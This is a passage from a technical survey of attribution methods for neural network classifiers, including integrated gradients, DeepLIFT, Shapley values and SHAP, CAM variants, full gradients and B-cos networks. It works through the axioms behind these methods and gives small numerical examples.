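A large gap between the sum of the scores and the change in output from the baseline proves that the numerical integration is too coarse. A small gap is weaker evidence that the integration is accurate, because errors in different pixels can cancel. For f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a black baseline (0, 0), the exact scores are (1, −1). Evaluating the gradient only at the input gives (2, −2), which has the correct sum of 0 although both scores are twice their exact values. Recomputing the scores with twice as many integration points and comparing them pixel by pixel would reveal this error.

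Even if the attributions sum exactly to the difference in output between the input and the baseline, this doesn't show that the baseline was sensible or that a straight line was the right path, because every path between the two gives the same total. An exact sum is therefore not enough evidence that a map is faithful.

### DeepLIFT

The idea of decomposing a difference is older than integrated gradients. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), a preprint on DeepLIFT, already required a neuron's contributions to sum to its difference from a reference activation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, developed the method further. They run the baseline through the network once and record every activation. If Δ is the difference between a value on the image and on the baseline, the contributions C of the inputs xᵢ to a neuron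 t must satisfy

Σᵢ C(Δxᵢ, Δt) = Δt.

They call this summation-to-delta. Applied to the output neuron, it is completeness.

Dividing a contribution by Δxᵢ gives a multiplier, which is like a derivative for a finite step. Multipliers combine across layers by the same chain rule as derivatives, so DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. For a weighted sum, the multipliers are the weights. For a ReLU or another function of one input, the Rescale rule uses Δy/Δz, where z is the function's input and y its output. In the two-pixel network with a black baseline, the three ReLUs have multipliers of 5/5, 1/1 and 0/−1. The resulting map is (6, −2), the same as with integrated gradients.

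The Rescale rule and integrated gradients agree here because the value z entering a first-layer ReLU changes at a constant rate as the input moves along the straight line, so the average slope of that ReLU along the line is exactly Δy/Δz. With one hidden layer and a linear output, the two methods therefore agree for every image and baseline, apart from cases where Δz is zero. In deeper networks, z no longer changes at a constant rate. Integrated gradients average the product of the slopes along the line, while DeepLIFT multiplies separate averages, and these usually differ. Sarpong and Commey cite a result by Ancona and colleagues that the two methods still agree in the limit of small input changes if the network has only linear layers and monotone activation functions.

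Multiplying separate averages makes DeepLIFT depend on how a network computes its function. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that have the same output for every input:

| Network | DeepLIFT at (3, 1) | Integrated gradients at (3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) | (2, −1) | (1.5, −0.5) |

The baseline is black and the output is 1 for both networks, so all four maps are complete. The second network subtracts 1 before the inner ReLU instead of after it, which changes the multipliers at both levels. Sundararajan and colleagues also list LRP among the methods that fail on this pair, but whether it fails depends on how its rule treats biases. The basic rule with biases in the denominator equals gradient times input and gives (3, −1) for both networks.

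They argue that training can end at either set of weights by accident, so the explanation shouldn't depend on which one it reaches. This is convincing for a customer who wants to know how a premium depends on the entries in a file, but less so for an engineer who wants to know how the network computed it, because the two networks use different steps.

DeepLIFT also needs far less computation, and it avoids one kind of jump that occurs with gradient times input. For a single ReLU with a bias of −10, the gradient times input score jumps from 0 to 10 as x rises past 10, while DeepLIFT's score rises continuously from 0. But in the two-pixel network, DeepLIFT's scores match those of integrated gradients, so they also jump from (0, 2) to (4.2, −2) near (2, 1).

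### Shapley values

Another way to divide the difference is to switch pixels from their baseline values to their image values one at a time, and credit each pixel with the change in output when it is switched. The result depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages over all orders. With a black baseline, the two-pixel network has two:

| Order | Route | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ first | (0, 0) → (3, 0) → (3, 1) | 6 | −2 |
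| x₂ first | (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (3, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Average | | 3.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values and integrated gradients both sum to 4, but they give x₂ opposite signs. If x₁ is still black, raising x₂ to 1 turns on the unit ReLU(2x₂ − x₁), and the output rises by 3. If x₁ is already 3, that unit stays off, and the output falls by 2. The straight line never reaches inputs where the unit is on, so integrated gradients include only the negative effect. Two complete maps of the same network, image and baseline therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether x₂ supports the class.

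For d pixels, let v(S) be the output when the pixels in the set S have their image values and the rest have their baseline values. The Shapley value of pixel i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S without i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the pixels in S come before i in a random order.

Lloyd Shapley introduced this formula in 1953 for dividing the payoff of a cooperative game, where v(∅) = 0. He proved that it is the only rule that satisfies the axioms of efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Efficiency requires the shares to sum to v for the full set of players. In attribution, this becomes completeness once f(x′) is subtracted from v.

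Sarpong and Commey outline the proof. Any game is a weighted sum of simple games, each with value 1 when all members of some group are present and 0 otherwise. In a simple game, players outside the group get 0 under the dummy axiom, and members share the 1 equally by symmetry and efficiency. Linearity then determines the attributions for every game. In the two-pixel network, the value is 6 for x₁ alone, 3 for x₂ alone and 4 for both together, so the pair's weight is 4 − 6 − 3 = −5. Each pixel is assigned half of that, giving 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 for x₁ and 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 for x₂.

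Shapley values are more stable than integrated gradients, because they change continuously with the image whenever f does. When the image changes from (2.1, 1) to (1.9, 1), integrated gradients jump, but the Shapley values only move from (1.7, 0.5) to (1.4, 0.6).

Their main disadvantage is the amount of computation they require. An exact calculation needs the output for all 2ᵈ sets, which Sarpong and Commey consider infeasible beyond about 20 features. Sampling random orders gives an unbiased estimate, but each order takes one network evaluation per pixel. Sundararajan and colleagues also worry that mixtures of image and baseline pixels may look unlike anything in the training data, and that the scores would then reflect how the network handles such inputs.

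### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee brought Shapley values into wide use with SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They describe an explanation as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. DeepLIFT fits this form, with f(x′) as the constant. They prove that, once v is fixed, only the Shapley values satisfy three conditions: the explanation must sum to the output, absent features must score zero, and if a feature's marginal contribution to every set is at least as large in a second model as in the first, its score must not be smaller in the second.

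The theorem doesn't determine v. One can fill in the absent features with a fixed baseline, with values from other examples, or with values that are plausible given the features that are present. The last two options agree only if the features are independent. For instance, if the two pixels always had equal values in the training data, (3, 0) would never occur, and a method that uses only plausible values would not use f(3, 0) = 6. Some researchers prefer to set features independently because that shows what the model does, while others object that it tests the model on impossible inputs. Sarpong and Commey recommend that authors state which version they used, since "SHAP value" alone doesn't identify the quantity.

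GradientSHAP and DeepSHAP, faster variants of SHAP for neural networks, do not always give Shapley values. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over several baselines, and DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. Sarpong and Commey describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, and DeepSHAP as exact for linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. The two-pixel network is a counterexample to both descriptions. With a black baseline, integrated gradients and the Rescale rule both give (6, −2), while the Shapley values are (3.5, 0.5).

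For f = min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a black baseline, DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and integrated gradients both give all the credit to x₁, the smaller value, while Shapley values give each pixel half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. Shrikumar and colleagues found the result of their own Rescale rule misleading, because both inputs matter to a minimum, and added the RevealCancel rule.

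As *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains, RevealCancel separates the positive and negative contributions to a neuron. It measures the effect of the positive part before and after adding the negative part, and averages the two. This applies the Shapley idea within each neuron, with the two parts as the players. For the minimum it gives (0.5, 0.5), and in the two-pixel network it gives exactly (3.5, 0.5), because no hidden unit there has more than one contribution of each sign. With many pixels per neuron, it only approximates the Shapley values.

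### Which axioms single out integrated gradients

A path method integrates the gradient along a route from baseline to image, which need not be the straight line that integrated gradients use. Sundararajan and colleagues made two claims about these methods that are incorrect as stated. The first is that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second is that integrated gradients are the only path method that also preserves symmetry.

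The claim about path methods comes from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman on sharing the cost of a joint project. In that setting, higher demand never lowers the cost, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that a network's output can fall as well as rise when an input increases, so scores may be negative, which allows methods that Friedman's setting excludes.

One example is a path that turns back on itself. For f = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and image (1, 1), suppose the path visits the corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 1) in that order. The pixel x₂ gains 1 each of the two times it rises, and x₁ loses 1 when it falls, so the map is (−1, 2). This map is complete and satisfies the other axioms in the claim, but x₁ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. No average of paths that move each pixel in only one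 direction could produce this map.

Lundstrom and colleagues repair the theorem by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which says that no pixel may get a negative score if the output never falls as pixels move from the baseline toward the image. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over one-directional paths. They extend the result to ReLU networks under some conditions on where the paths run. The new axiom also repairs two other uniqueness claims, both from 2020, in which they found the same error.

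The repaired theorem still allows many different attributions. Both orders in the Shapley table are one-directional paths, so (6, −2), (1, 3) and every weighted average of the two satisfy all the axioms. The standard axioms therefore permit any score from −2 to 3 for x₂ in the two-pixel network.

The symmetry claim fails because the symmetry axiom only applies to pixels whose values match each other in both the image and the baseline. Lerma and Lucas constructed paths that are straight in those cases and curved in all others. They admit that their example is artificial, and they see no reason to give up straight lines.

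*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives several correct uniqueness theorems. One shows that, among methods that use a single one-directional path, only integrated gradients satisfies both symmetry and affine scale invariance. Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's unit changes, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius.

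Another theorem requires completeness, linearity, scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality, without assuming a path. Proportionality means that if the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each input's score must be proportional to its value. Shapley values satisfy all of these conditions except proportionality. For f = (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 3), integrated gradients divide the output of 64 into 16 and 48, while Shapley values give 19 and 45. Proportionality is therefore the only condition in this theorem that favors integrated gradients over Shapley values. It is a natural rule for investors who pool their money, but the paper concedes that it seems less natural for machine learning.

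A third theorem replaces proportionality with a condition on derivatives. If one function's derivative with respect to pixel i is at least as large as another function's derivative with respect to pixel j everywhere between baseline and image, then the score of i per unit of change in that pixel must be at least as large as that of j. Together with completeness, linearity and dummy, this condition again makes integrated gradients the only method for smooth functions.

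The last one requires that credit for a product of powers be divided among the inputs in proportion to their exponents. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with a zero baseline, integrated gradients therefore give x₁ a share of 100/101, whereas Shapley values give each input half. For functions that equal their Taylor series, integrated gradients is the only method that follows this rule and whose scores for the Taylor approximations converge to its scores for the function itself.

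None of these theorems fixes the path in advance, although Sarpong and Commey say they all do. The first assumes only that the method uses some one-directional path, and the straight line then follows from the axioms. The other three don't assume a path. Still, according to the paper that presents these theorems, it is doubtful that a single best method exists, and the paper's less common axioms may indicate where integrated gradients are preferable.

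### The baseline as part of the claim

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with an output near zero, so that the scores can be read as shares of f(x) itself. The baseline should also contain no signal. An image of a microscope with a tiny adversarial change may score zero for "elephant", but if it were used as the baseline, the map would partly describe the microscope. For object recognition, they suggest a black image. They add that random noise would also work but might show edges less cleanly.

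With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the image scores zero however much the network relies on it, because it matches the baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this is a problem for a photograph of a blackbird. In the two-pixel network with baseline (0, 1), x₂ scores 0 for the same reason, although it would score −2 against a black baseline.

Using the average input as the baseline only moves the problem to inputs near the average. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) tested attribution methods on the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model with three variables, using the mean state as the baseline. All three variables showed little importance near the centre, where inputs are close to the mean. The paper regards an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question explicit, but warns that a mean state that never occurs in the data may mislead.

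Choosing a baseline to fit the question seems better. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025) explains how a classifier finds tumours in microscope slides. It rejects a baseline of zeros because zeros may have an unintended meaning to the network, and the data set's mean because it tends to resemble the most common class. For a slide with a tumour, its baseline is a sample of patches from slides without one. The scores then add up to the difference between this slide and healthy tissue, which is what a pathologist would want to know. But the map is specific to that comparison, and another sample of healthy patches could change it.

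Averaging over many baselines makes the result depend less on any one of them. A TensorFlow tutorial averages the maps for a black and a white baseline, and expected gradients average over training images. Lundstrom and colleagues show that completeness survives in the form

sum of the scores = f(x) − average of f(x′).

In the two-pixel network, averaging the maps for (0, 0) and (0, 1) gives (3.5, −1), which sums to 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. The user still has to choose which baselines to average, and the reference is no longer a single image. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds that expected gradients are computationally demanding because they need many passes through the network. *FRInGe* (2026) calls the baseline "not a benign implementation detail", because different baselines can change an explanation qualitatively, and reviews attempts to reduce this dependence.

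### Paths other than the straight line

Researchers also change the path, usually to remove noise. A straight line from a black image to the input image passes through inputs unlike the training data, where gradients can fluctuate wildly. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several alternatives, including a path that starts from a blurred image and sharpens it, and Guided Integrated Gradients, which uses a path selected for low gradients.

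All of these keep the sum exact, because the total depends only on the endpoints. Their effect on the other axioms is less obvious. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) gives a proof that the guided path preserves symmetry, and the argument looks sound. Two symmetric pixels that start with equal values have equal gradients, so the algorithm moves them at the same rate and they stay equal. Sarpong and Commey state instead that the path loses symmetry because it depends on the gradient. Linearity is more likely to fail. The path depends on the network, so two networks and their sum may each get a different path, and the maps of the two networks then need not add up to the map of their sum.

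*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three paths with three baselines on 500 ImageNet photographs. It used DiffID, a removal-test score for which higher is better:

| Path | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blurred image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

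The paper introduces the spectral path and concludes that it depends least on the baseline, and these numbers support that conclusion. But the choice of baseline matters about as much as the choice of path. Replacing black with a blurred image nearly doubled the score of the straight line and reduced its gap to the spectral path from 0.189 to 0.010. With the mean colour as the baseline, the guided path scored slightly higher than the spectral path. A comparison that uses only black baselines may therefore credit a new path with an improvement that ordinary integrated gradients would have achieved with a better baseline.

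## Exact decompositions from the network's own structure

A decomposition needs no baseline if the network's formula expresses the output as a sum, whereas integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all require one. Many image classifiers end in such a sum, and any other ReLU network can be rewritten as a sum by counting its biases as terms.

### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, studied networks that end in global average pooling and one linear layer. The pooling step replaces each feature map of the last convolutional layer with its average. Let Aₖ(p) be the value of feature map k at position p, and wₖ the weight that connects this map to the class. If the division by the number of positions is absorbed into the weights, the class score is

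f = Σₖ wₖ · Σₚ Aₖ(p).

Swapping the two sums gives

f = Σₚ Σₖ wₖAₖ(p) = Σₚ M(p).

M is the class activation map (CAM). It sums exactly to the score because Zhou and colleagues set the final bias to zero, which had little or no effect on accuracy.

CAM meets all three kinds of criterion from the first section at the level of the last feature maps. Everything after those maps is linear, so setting the activations at any group of positions to zero lowers the score by exactly the sum of the entries in M at those positions.

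However, these positions are coarser than pixels. In the version of VGG that Zhou and colleagues used, M has 14 by 14 = 196 entries, which software enlarges to cover the whole image. Each entry depends, through many non-linear layers, on a large region of the image that overlaps neighbouring regions. Blacking out the pixels under one entry therefore doesn't have the effect predicted from M.

Networks that end in several fully connected layers have to be rebuilt and retrained before they can use CAM. Zhou and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as 1–2% in most cases, which matches the increase in top-5 error, the share of images whose true class is not among the five highest scores. The top-1 error rose more, from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGG and from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet. For AlexNet it rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, or to 44.9% with two extra convolutional layers.

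### Grad-CAM and HiResCAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need for retraining. In place of wₖ they use the average derivative of the score over the Z positions of feature map k:

αₖ = (1/Z) · Σₚ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p), and the map is ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ(p)).

If the network ends in global average pooling, all the derivatives for one feature map are equal, so averaging them changes nothing. The map before the ReLU therefore sums to the class score, apart from a final bias. The ReLU removes negative values, which lower the score, so the displayed map can sum to more than the score.

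In other networks the derivatives differ between positions, and when Grad-CAM averages them, its map no longer sums to the score. Suppose the last convolutional layer has a single feature map with two positions and values (3, 1), and the final layer weights them by 2 and −2. The score is 4, but the average derivative is 0, so Grad-CAM returns (0, 0). If the second weight is −1 instead, the score is 5 and Grad-CAM returns (1.5, 0.5). This map shows the second position as evidence for the class, although that position lowers the score by 1.

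Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, multiply each activation by its own derivative without averaging first:

HiResCAM(p) = Σₖ ∂f/∂Aₖ(p) · Aₖ(p).

HiResCAM is gradient times input, applied to the last feature maps instead of the pixels. In the two examples, it gives (6, −2) and (6, −1), which sum to the correct scores. If a network ends in one fully connected layer, the gradients are that layer's weights, so the HiResCAM entries are all the terms of the score except the bias.

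| End of the network | CAM | Grad-CAM before its ReLU | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling and one linear layer (ResNet, GoogLeNet, DenseNet) | Exact | Same as CAM, up to a factor | Same as CAM, up to a factor |
| One fully connected layer with a weight for each position | Not applicable | Not exact | Exact, except for the bias |
| Several fully connected layers (VGG) | Not applicable | No guarantee | No guarantee |

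In the last row, the HiResCAM entries still sum to the score apart from biases, for the same reason that gradient times input does. But zeroing a position can switch later units on or off, so the position's entry no longer predicts how zeroing it changes the score.

The recommendation in the paper's title therefore matters less than it seems, because the first row includes many of the most common networks. Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet-34 and a DenseNet-121 to make the two methods differ. They then measured each map's distance from the locations the model used, and report 0 for HiResCAM and between 0.63 and 3.03 for Grad-CAM, depending on the class. HiResCAM scores 0 by definition, since those locations are defined by the same products it computes. The Grad-CAM distances do show that averaging changes the map.

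The change can mislead people. In chest CT scans, Grad-CAM made it seem that a network had detected lung abnormalities from the heart and the body wall, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs. Viewers are unlikely to notice such errors. Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps for ordinary photographs, and for 18 of the 20 classes they more often chose Grad-CAM's map as the one focused on the object.

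### Gradient plus biases

The sum can also reach the pixels themselves, as it does with gradient times input in ReLU networks without biases. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, extended this to networks with biases. They treat each bias bⱼ as a weight on an extra input that always equals 1. The enlarged network has no biases, so gradient times input is exact for it, and

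f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ.

For example, suppose the first term of the two-pixel network becomes ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ − 1). At (3, 1) this unit returns 4, so the output is 4 − 1 + 0 = 3. The gradient is still (2, −2), so gradient times input is (6, −2), which sums to 4. The output's derivative with respect to the new bias of −1 is 1, so the bias contributes −1 and the total is 3.

Integrated gradients with a black baseline give (4.8, −1.8) here, which also sums to 3. They spread the effect of the bias over the pixels, whereas full gradients keep it as a separate term. That term depends on the image, because it drops to zero when the unit is off.

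For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, full gradients assign the whole output of 1 to the outer constant and nothing to x. Srinivas and Fleuret consider it an advantage that the method needs no baseline. The decomposition is algebraically correct, but it doesn't show which part of the input produced the output.

For activation functions other than the ReLU, Srinivas and Fleuret define an implicit bias as the function's output minus its gradient times its input. For the GELU at z = 1, it is −0.24. With this definition the equation holds for any differentiable network, but only because its last term is defined as the remainder. They found that the implicit biases from batch normalisation, which shifts activations by stored averages, were often much larger than the explicit ones.

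### Why one score per pixel is not enough

Srinivas and Fleuret also proved that a map with one score per pixel cannot in general have both of the following properties:

- **Completeness.** Their version is looser than requiring the scores to sum to the output. Some fixed function must recover f(x) from the map and the image.
- **Weak dependence.** Within a region where no unit switches on or off, the network is a linear function w · x + b. The map must be constant in that region and depend only on w and b.

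For D pixels, w and b together contain D + 1 numbers, but the map has only D, so two different linear functions must share a map. By completeness, they have the same output at every image in the region. Linear functions that agree throughout a region are identical, which is a contradiction. A second part of the proof applies the argument to differences from a baseline, where it works if the image and the baseline lie in different regions.

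The counting step requires the map to change continuously with w and b, which the proof doesn't state. Otherwise, one could store two numbers as a single number by interleaving their digits. Practical methods don't do this, so the omission is harmless.

The original and modified two-pixel networks illustrate the conflict. Both have the gradient (2, −2) at (3, 1), but their outputs are 4 and 3, so the gradient alone can't determine the output. Deconvolution doesn't satisfy weak dependence as Srinivas and Fleuret define it, although they say it does. Changing the output weight of a unit that is off leaves w and b unchanged, yet it changed the deconvolution map of the two-pixel network.

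Integrated gradients fail weak dependence instead. Take the network

f = x₁ + 3x₂ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1).

This is a continuous version of their example, because the original jumps to zero in places and so can't be a ReLU network. When both pixels exceed 1, the function equals 3x₁ + x₂, so the output is more sensitive to x₁. But with a black baseline, integrated gradients give (2.5, 3.5) at (1.5, 1.5) and (10, 6) at (4, 4), so the ranking of the pixels reverses between the two points. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive. It is less so if the attributions are meant to explain how the output rose from black, since x₂ contributed more over the first part of the path.

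The theorem doesn't apply to ReLU networks without biases. There the gradient satisfies weak dependence, and multiplying it by the image recovers the output.

Full gradients satisfy both properties by using more numbers than there are pixels. Srinivas and Fleuret combine them into a single map, FullGrad. They take absolute values, rescale each component to run from 0 to 1, enlarge it to the size of the image and add up the results. The map's values no longer sum exactly to the network's output, and they describe FullGrad as approximate. The equation doesn't determine how to combine the components, and they found that the best way varied with the data set and the test.

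The list of bias terms also depends on how the network is written. Replacing ReLU(z) with ReLU(ReLU(z) + 5) − 5 does not change the output, but it adds terms with biases of 5 and −5. These terms cancel in the exact sum, but not in a map that takes their absolute values.

### B-cos networks

Removing all biases makes gradient times input exact, but the resulting map is usually noisy. *B-cos Networks* (Böhle, Fritz and Schiele, 2022) describes the exact linear summaries of ReLU networks as "generally not intuitively interpretable for humans". Böhle and colleagues therefore changed the network so that training would produce more readable weights.

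A B-cos unit scales its weight vector to length 1, written ŵ, and multiplies the weighted sum by a power of the cosine of the angle between the weights and the input:

B-cos(x) = (ŵ · x) · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

With B = 1 this is an ordinary linear unit. A larger B reduces the output of badly aligned weights. For the input (3, 1) and B = 2:

| Weights before scaling | Angle to the input | Linear output | B-cos output |
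|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 0° | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| (2, −1) | 45° | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| (0, 1) | 72° | 1.00 | 0.32 |

Counting the cosine factor as part of the weights gives a linear formula. In the second row, ŵ is (0.89, −0.45) and the factor is 0.71, so the effective weights are (0.63, −0.32). Multiplying them by the input gives contributions of (1.90, −0.32), which sum to 1.58.

The same step turns a whole layer into a matrix W̃ that depends on the layer's input. Without biases, the network is a product of such matrices:

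f(x) = W̃_L · … · W̃₂ · W̃₁ · x = W(x) · x.

The row of W(x) for a class contains a weight for each input value, and multiplying each value by its weight gives a map that sums exactly to the class score. The weights are specific to this image, since another image has different cosines.

Training aligns the weights with the image because each unit's output is limited. A B-cos unit can't return more than the length of its input, and it reaches that limit only if its weights point in the same direction as the input. The network reaches its maximum only if the units in every layer do. Böhle and colleagues train with binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and always rewards a higher score for the correct class. To raise that score, the weights have to align with patterns typical of the class. At B = 2 the pressure to align is moderate, since a unit whose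 weights are at 45° to its input still returns half its maximum.

They also add three inverted colour channels (1 minus red, 1 minus green and 1 minus blue) to each image. Black pixels then have nonzero values, so they can receive a score, which they cannot with gradient times input.

The cost in accuracy on ImageNet was small:

| Network | Standard accuracy | B-cos accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 69.0% | 69.6% |
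| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 73.3% |
| Inception v3 | 77.3% | 75.4% |

Longer training closed the gap for DenseNet-121. Training and inference took up to 60% longer than for a standard network of the same size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4% but made the maps easier to read and better at locating objects.

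In *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023) added attention layers and bias-free normalisation to B-cos networks, and their best models exceeded 80% accuracy on ImageNet. They treat attention as an input-dependent linear map, so the attention weights enter W(x) as fixed numbers. Some LRP rules also hold these weights fixed.

### Converting pretrained models

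Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *B-cosification*, showed that most of a standard network can stay as it is when converted to a B-cos network, because it already amounts to one with biases, weights of any length and B = 1. They adapted the first layer to the six colour channels without changing the output, then removed the biases, raised B to 2 and fine-tuned. This reached the same accuracy as training a B-cos network from scratch, but 4.7 times faster for DenseNet-121 and 9 times faster for a small vision transformer. It also worked for CLIP, a large model that matches images to text.

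Their analysis weakens the original argument for alignment. If batch normalisation follows a B-cos layer, it cancels any scaling of the weights and can enlarge the output, so the simple limit on each unit's output no longer holds. The cosine factor still favours aligned inputs, but the evidence for readable weights in these newer models is mainly empirical.

*Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the same formula to image generators. *FaCT* (2025) uses it to explain the logit through concepts as well as pixels, by combining B-cos layers with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations in terms of a few learned concepts.

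Results on chest X-rays are mixed. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) reports one comparison in which the built-in map scored 13.2 for how well it pointed to the abnormality, while Grad-CAM on a standard network scored 14.1. One of two variants designed to avoid artefacts scored 16.2 on this measure, but its score for overlap with the marked region was 4.6, compared with 15.6 for Grad-CAM.

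*Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) argues that standard pretrained networks already have meaningfully aligned weights, so the redesign may not be needed. The paper reveals this alignment by softening the backward pass to approximate an average of the linear map over nearby inputs. If this is right, much of the noise in ordinary gradients comes from computing them at a single input. But an averaged map may not reproduce the output at the image itself, so the method lacks the exactness of B-cos networks.

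### Whether an exact formula is an explanation

Exact formulas are easy to produce. For any model and any nonzero image, the weights f(x) · x/‖x‖² reproduce the output exactly and are perfectly aligned with the image. In the original two-pixel network, they are (1.2, 0.4), with contributions of 3.6 and 0.4 that sum to 4. Drawn as a picture, these weights would be a copy of the photograph, and they contain no information about the network apart from its output. An attribution map can therefore be exact and resemble the object without explaining how the network produced its output.

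B-cos maps are better justified because they come from the weights the network applies. *B-cos GNNs* (2026), which extends the method to graph neural networks, argues that alignment makes the decomposition meaningful as well as exact, since a unit responds strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. This is a good reason to prefer W(x) to an arbitrary exact formula, but other formulas may also be reasonable.

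The B-cos unit with weights (2, −1) also has an ordinary gradient, (0.79, −0.79). Multiplying it by the input (3, 1) gives (2.37, −0.79), which also sums to 1.58. The two maps differ because W(x) treats the cosine as fixed, while the gradient includes how it changes with the input. Setting x₂ to zero raises the output by 0.82, which is much closer to the gradient's prediction of 0.79 than to W(x)'s 0.32. Setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1.78, which is closer to W(x)'s prediction of 1.90 than to the gradient's 2.37.

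B-cos networks are usually called "inherently interpretable", which is also a stronger claim than an exact map supports. Sarpong and Commey define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone, and attribution as the narrower task of dividing up one prediction. A B-cos DenseNet-121 divides up each prediction exactly, but nobody can tell from its structure which W(x) it will form for a new photograph.

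The maps can still reveal problems that people would otherwise miss. Böhle and colleagues used them to find several neurons in their DenseNet that respond to watermarks. Watermarks could help a classifier if only some classes have them. Measuring how much a particular prediction depends on a watermark would require removing it and running the network again.

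## Predicting how the output changes, and what no map can predict

If a map's scores predicted how deleting a watermark changes the network's output, the network would not have to be run again to measure the change. The scores would also predict the effects of the many deletions that nobody has time to try.

In the two-pixel network, let removing a pixel mean setting it to 0. From the image (3, 1) there are three possible removals:

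| Removed | Remaining input | Output | Drop from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | (0, 1) | 3 | 1 |
| x₂ | (3, 0) | 6 | −2 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0 | 4 |

Scores of 1 for x₁ and −2 for x₂ match the drop in output when each pixel is removed alone. But these scores sum to −1, and removing both pixels lowers the output by 4, so no pair of scores matches all three drops.

### Sensitivity-n

In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona and colleagues turned this kind of forecast into a family of criteria. A map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of exactly n pixels, the scores add up to the drop in output from removing those pixels. If n is the total number of pixels, this is completeness. If n is 1, only the occlusion map qualifies, since it scores each pixel by the drop in output from removing that pixel alone. In the two-pixel network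 the occlusion map is (1, −2), which satisfies sensitivity-1 but fails sensitivity-2. Integrated gradients, with (6, −2), and Shapley values, with (3.5, 0.5), satisfy sensitivity-2 but fail sensitivity-1.

Ancona and colleagues prove that five methods (gradient times input, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, the epsilon rule and occlusion) all satisfy sensitivity-n for every n only if the model is linear. Their proof uses two features whose joint removal has a different effect from the sum of their separate removals. If each feature's score matches the effect of removing it alone, the sum of the two scores cannot match the effect of removing both.

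The proof wrongly assumes that every non-linear model has such a pair. The function x₁² + x₂² is non-linear, but its occlusion scores are exact for every set of pixels. Interaction, where the effect of one pixel depends on the value of another, rules out an exact map. If a function is a sum of one-pixel functions, the drops add up, even if those functions are non-linear.

The interaction in the two-pixel network is 4 − 1 − (−2) = 5. Most of it comes from the unit ReLU(2x₂ − x₁), which is off at (3, 1) but adds 4 to the output when x₁ is removed and x₂ remains. The other 1 comes from ReLU(2x₁ − x₂). Removing x₂ raises this unit from 5 to 6 when x₁ is present, but doesn't change it when x₁ is absent. The mismatch grows with the number of pixels, because d pixels have d scores but 2ᵈ − 1 possible removals, or 1,023 for ten pixels.

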